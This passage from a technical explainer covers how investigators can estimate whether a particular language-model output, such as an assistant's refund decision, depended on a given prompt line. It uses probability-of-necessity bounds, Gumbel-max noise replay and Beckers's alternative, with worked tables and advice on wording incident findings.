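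If the assistant refused a refund, the company might ask how likely it is that adding the policy line would have changed the result. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency, which is at least (p − q)/(1 − q). With A and B present, adding C would have turned at least 7 of every 12 refusals (58%) into refunds. The line can therefore be enough to reverse most refusals even though most refunds would have been given without it.

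The rates should come from the prompt in the incident, including that customer's message, because an average across many messages can be a poor guide to any one of them. For example, a line might raise the average refund rate from 50% to 60% by deciding the outcome for 10% of the messages and making no difference to the rest.

The probability of necessity measures but-for causation, so it is low for any factor with a good substitute, even if the factor counts as a cause under the original Halpern-Pearl definition.

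### What monotonicity adds

Monotonicity is the assumption that the factor never prevents the outcome. In the table of paired runs, it means that no pair has a refund only in the run without C. The probability of necessity then equals its lower bound, 1 − q/p, which is 7% for the policy line and 93% for the instruction to please customers.

Monotonicity is a stronger claim than saying that the policy line raises the refund rate. The line could make refunds more common overall but occasionally lead the assistant to ask for a receipt when it would otherwise have issued the refund immediately. A rise in the rate therefore can't prove monotonicity, though a fall would disprove it.

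Some studies of language models make the assumption anyway. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses it to calculate how necessary and sufficient each step of a model's reasoning is. Without it, investigators can still report bounds. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives them for outcomes with several ordered levels, such as no refund, a partial refund and a full refund.

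### Replaying the same randomness

The chance element in a language model's output comes from random numbers, which software can store and use again. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this to generate the text that a model would have written if an earlier part of the text had been different. They chose tokens with the Gumbel-max method:

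1. For each possible next token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and convert it to noise, g = −log(−log u).
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, this method selects each token in proportion to its probability. To generate a counterfactual output, the investigator changes the prompt, recalculates the probabilities and reuses the stored noise.

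Suppose that a single token, "Yes" or "No", decides the refund. With a certain line in the prompt, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and without it they are 50% each. The logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92 with the line, and −0.69 for both tokens without it. These are two runs with invented noise:

| Run | Token | Noise | Total with the line | Total without the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | **0.49** | **0.31** |
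| 1 | No | 0.10 | −0.82 | −0.59 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.40 | **−0.11** | −0.29 |
| 2 | No | 0.60 | −0.32 | **−0.09** |

Both customers got a refund with the line in the prompt. Without it, only the first would have got one. Over many runs, removing the line would eliminate 17% of the refunds, which is the lower bound on the probability of necessity.

The match with the lower bound follows from an assumption built into the method. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced the method for questions about medical treatment, such as whether a patient who died would have lived under another policy. The paper proves that the method satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that the result can switch to another option only if that option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. When there are only two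 options, stability implies monotonicity, so replaying a yes-or-no token always gives the lower bound.

The preference for the original token can also be misleading. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another version, the agent meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 with the lion, although it was cautious with the bear. They propose labeling each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carrying over the label instead of the token.

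If nobody stored the sampling noise, an investigator can infer possible values for it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to sample from the noise values that would have produced the observed text. Many different values could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

Inferring the noise works best with the model that wrote the text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) inferred noise from students' writing to generate improved versions that stayed close to the originals. On one set of summaries, the similarity score rose from 0.56 with an ordinary model to 0.80 after that model was trained on student writing. The paper attributes the lower score to the ordinary model giving the students' text a low probability, so that the inferred noise mostly reflected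 the mismatch between the model and the students' writing.

Replay is practical with open models. *DiFR* (2025) notes that vLLM, a program for running them, accepts a seed for its random numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a similar program, has a separate seed for each request, which makes outputs repeatable even above temperature zero. But when generation resumes partway through a text, restarting from the original seed would match the random numbers to the wrong tokens, so Chatzi and colleagues stored the random number generator's state at every step.

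Outputs from commercial services are harder to reproduce because, as Thinking Machines notes, they can vary even at temperature zero. Investigators should therefore replay the unchanged prompt before editing it. If the output differs from the original, rounding differences between runs could also explain some of the changes seen after an edit.

### Beckers's objection

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) objects that the Gumbel-max method treats one way of drawing tokens as part of the model. Beckers views a language model as a set of probabilities for outputs given prompts. Developers can draw from those probabilities in many ways, which all produce each output at the same rate but can give different counterfactuals.

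An example from Oberst and Sontag shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the assistant chooses among four offers, and an edit to the prompt changes their probabilities as shown in the second and third columns. The offer names are invented, but the probabilities come from the paper. The last two columns apply to a customer who got a refund under the original prompt.

| Offer | Original prompt | Edited prompt | Counterfactual, Gumbel-max | Counterfactual, Beckers |
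|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refund | 25% | 25% | 77% | 25% |
| Voucher | 30% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Repair | 20% | 50% | 23% | 50% |

Another common way to sample is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per offer and pick the offer whose segment contains a random number. With the offers in the order of the table, a refund under the original prompt means the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the edited prompt, that range is the voucher's segment, so every refund would have been a voucher. If the repair comes before the voucher in the order, every refund would have been a repair. With Gumbel-max, most refunds would have stayed refunds. The refund rate is 25% under both prompts, whichever sampler the software uses.

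According to Beckers, using the software's real sampler doesn't solve the problem. If the software takes its seed from the clock, what the model would have written could depend on when the software ran.

Beckers's simpler method treats each draw as truly random. The original output then carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced:

P(counterfactual output | original prompt and output, edited prompt) = P(output | edited prompt)

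The investigator runs the edited prompt as many times as necessary. This needs no stored noise, so it also works with commercial models. To add counterfactual stability, the investigator can exclude the outcomes it forbids and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the table, that would leave a 33% chance of a refund and a 67% chance of a repair, which still differs from the Gumbel-max result.

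Beckers also compares the methods in a case where stability excludes nothing. Three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the second one occurs. Under another prompt, the probabilities would be 40%, 0% and 60%. The simpler method keeps the 40% and 60% for the first and third outcomes, while Gumbel-max gives them 35% and 65%. Beckers argues that nothing in the observation justifies this shift toward the third outcome.

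Under Beckers's method, the probability of necessity is 1 − q, the chance that a fresh run without the factor would not produce the outcome. The Gumbel-max figures below assume that one yes-or-no token decides the refund:

| Factor | Bounds | Gumbel-max | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy line, with A and B present | 7% to 13% | 7% | 12% |
| Instruction to please, with only B present | 93% to 100% | 93% | 94% |
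| A line that raises the rate from 50% to 60% | 17% to 83% | 17% | 50% |
| A line that leaves the rate at 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% | 50% |

The Gumbel-max figure does depend on the choice of sampler, as the objection says, and both Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. acknowledge that other choices are possible. But the last row shows a weakness in the simpler method. If someone adds a comma that has no effect on the probabilities, the method still gives a 50% chance that the refund would not have happened without the comma. That figure reflects only ordinary variation between runs, because rerunning the unchanged prompt would also fail to produce a refund half the time.

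Which method to use depends on the question. If a company's own software uses Gumbel-max and has stored the noise, a replay shows what that system would have produced, which may be what the company wants to know. If the company has only rates, they don't sufficiently support either method's single figure, so it is safer to report the bounds.

### Long outputs

A refund decision usually depends on more than one token, and changing an early token can alter everything after it. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the noise for the rest. The second sentence stayed the same, but the story soon diverged, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. In tests on 4,000 edited responses, replaying the noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh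 noise did, but the text still changed.

Ravfogel and colleagues found similar side effects when they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. The original model had written that Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308. In the replayed version, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108.

Stored noise is also tied to a position in the text, not to a word or idea. If editing the prompt adds a word near the start of the reply, the noise that helped select "refund" now applies at a different point in the sentence. Counterfactual stability for each token therefore doesn't guarantee monotonicity for the whole reply.

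The effect of removing part of the prompt can depend on whether the investigator keeps the earlier part of the reply or regenerates it. Suppose the assistant wrote, "Our policy allows refunds on request. I have refunded your $40." If the investigator removes the policy line from the prompt but keeps the first sentence of the reply, the second sentence probably remains very likely, because the first still states that refunds are allowed. If the model regenerates the whole reply, the first sentence will probably disappear, and the refund will depend on the defect report and the instruction to please customers.

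Methods that score a recorded response, such as the one in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep all of the response's text fixed. In this example, the policy line could score high because the response's first sentence becomes unlikely without it, even though 88% of regenerated replies would still offer a refund.

Chatzi and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in invented census records. They changed a fictional person's sex and looked at the income the model then generated. For the direct effect, they kept the details between sex and income, such as marital status and occupation, unchanged. For the total effect, they let the model regenerate those details too. With Llama 3 8B, most incomes stayed the same or fell when they changed a man to a woman, and stayed the same or rose when they changed a woman to a man. The total effect varied more. The original records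 had the same median income for men and women, so comparing the medians would not have revealed the pattern.

When an agent uses tools, the outside world adds its own randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* tested a method for handling this on a simulated mobile network, which an agent set up from an operator's request. The method estimated how the network would have performed after a different request. It replayed the agent's stored noise, inferred the network's random conditions from its recorded performance, and ran a simpler simulator under those conditions. The average error for data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the main simulation with new random conditions. A company could face the same problem if its refund assistant consults a fraud check whose results vary.

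### Wording a finding about one incident

When an investigator has measured only rates, the report should give both and state what they imply about the incident. For Tuesday's refund, it could read: "The assistant offered a refund in 95% of runs with the policy line in the prompt and 88% without it. The assistant would probably have offered this refund anyway, since at most 13% of such refunds depended on the line." For the instruction to please customers, with only the defect report present, it could read: "The assistant very probably would not have offered this refund without the instruction." If a line raises the rate from 50% to 60%, the rates support only a weaker statement: "The line makes refunds more common, but we can't tell whether this one depended on it."

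Sampling error in the rates also affects the bounds. With 100 runs of each prompt, rates of 95% and 88% are compatible with no difference, so the lower bound could be zero. The upper bound could be about 20%, which is still low enough to support the claim that the output probably would have happened anyway.

Investigators should also report how they removed the factor and whether the model regenerated the whole reply. If they give a single probability instead of bounds, they should name the assumption behind it, such as monotonicity or independent draws. Claims about a single output need particular care when the rates are missing. In the Grok incident, for example, xAI's published account supports the claim that three lines in the prompt made extremist replies more common, but not that any particular post depended on them.
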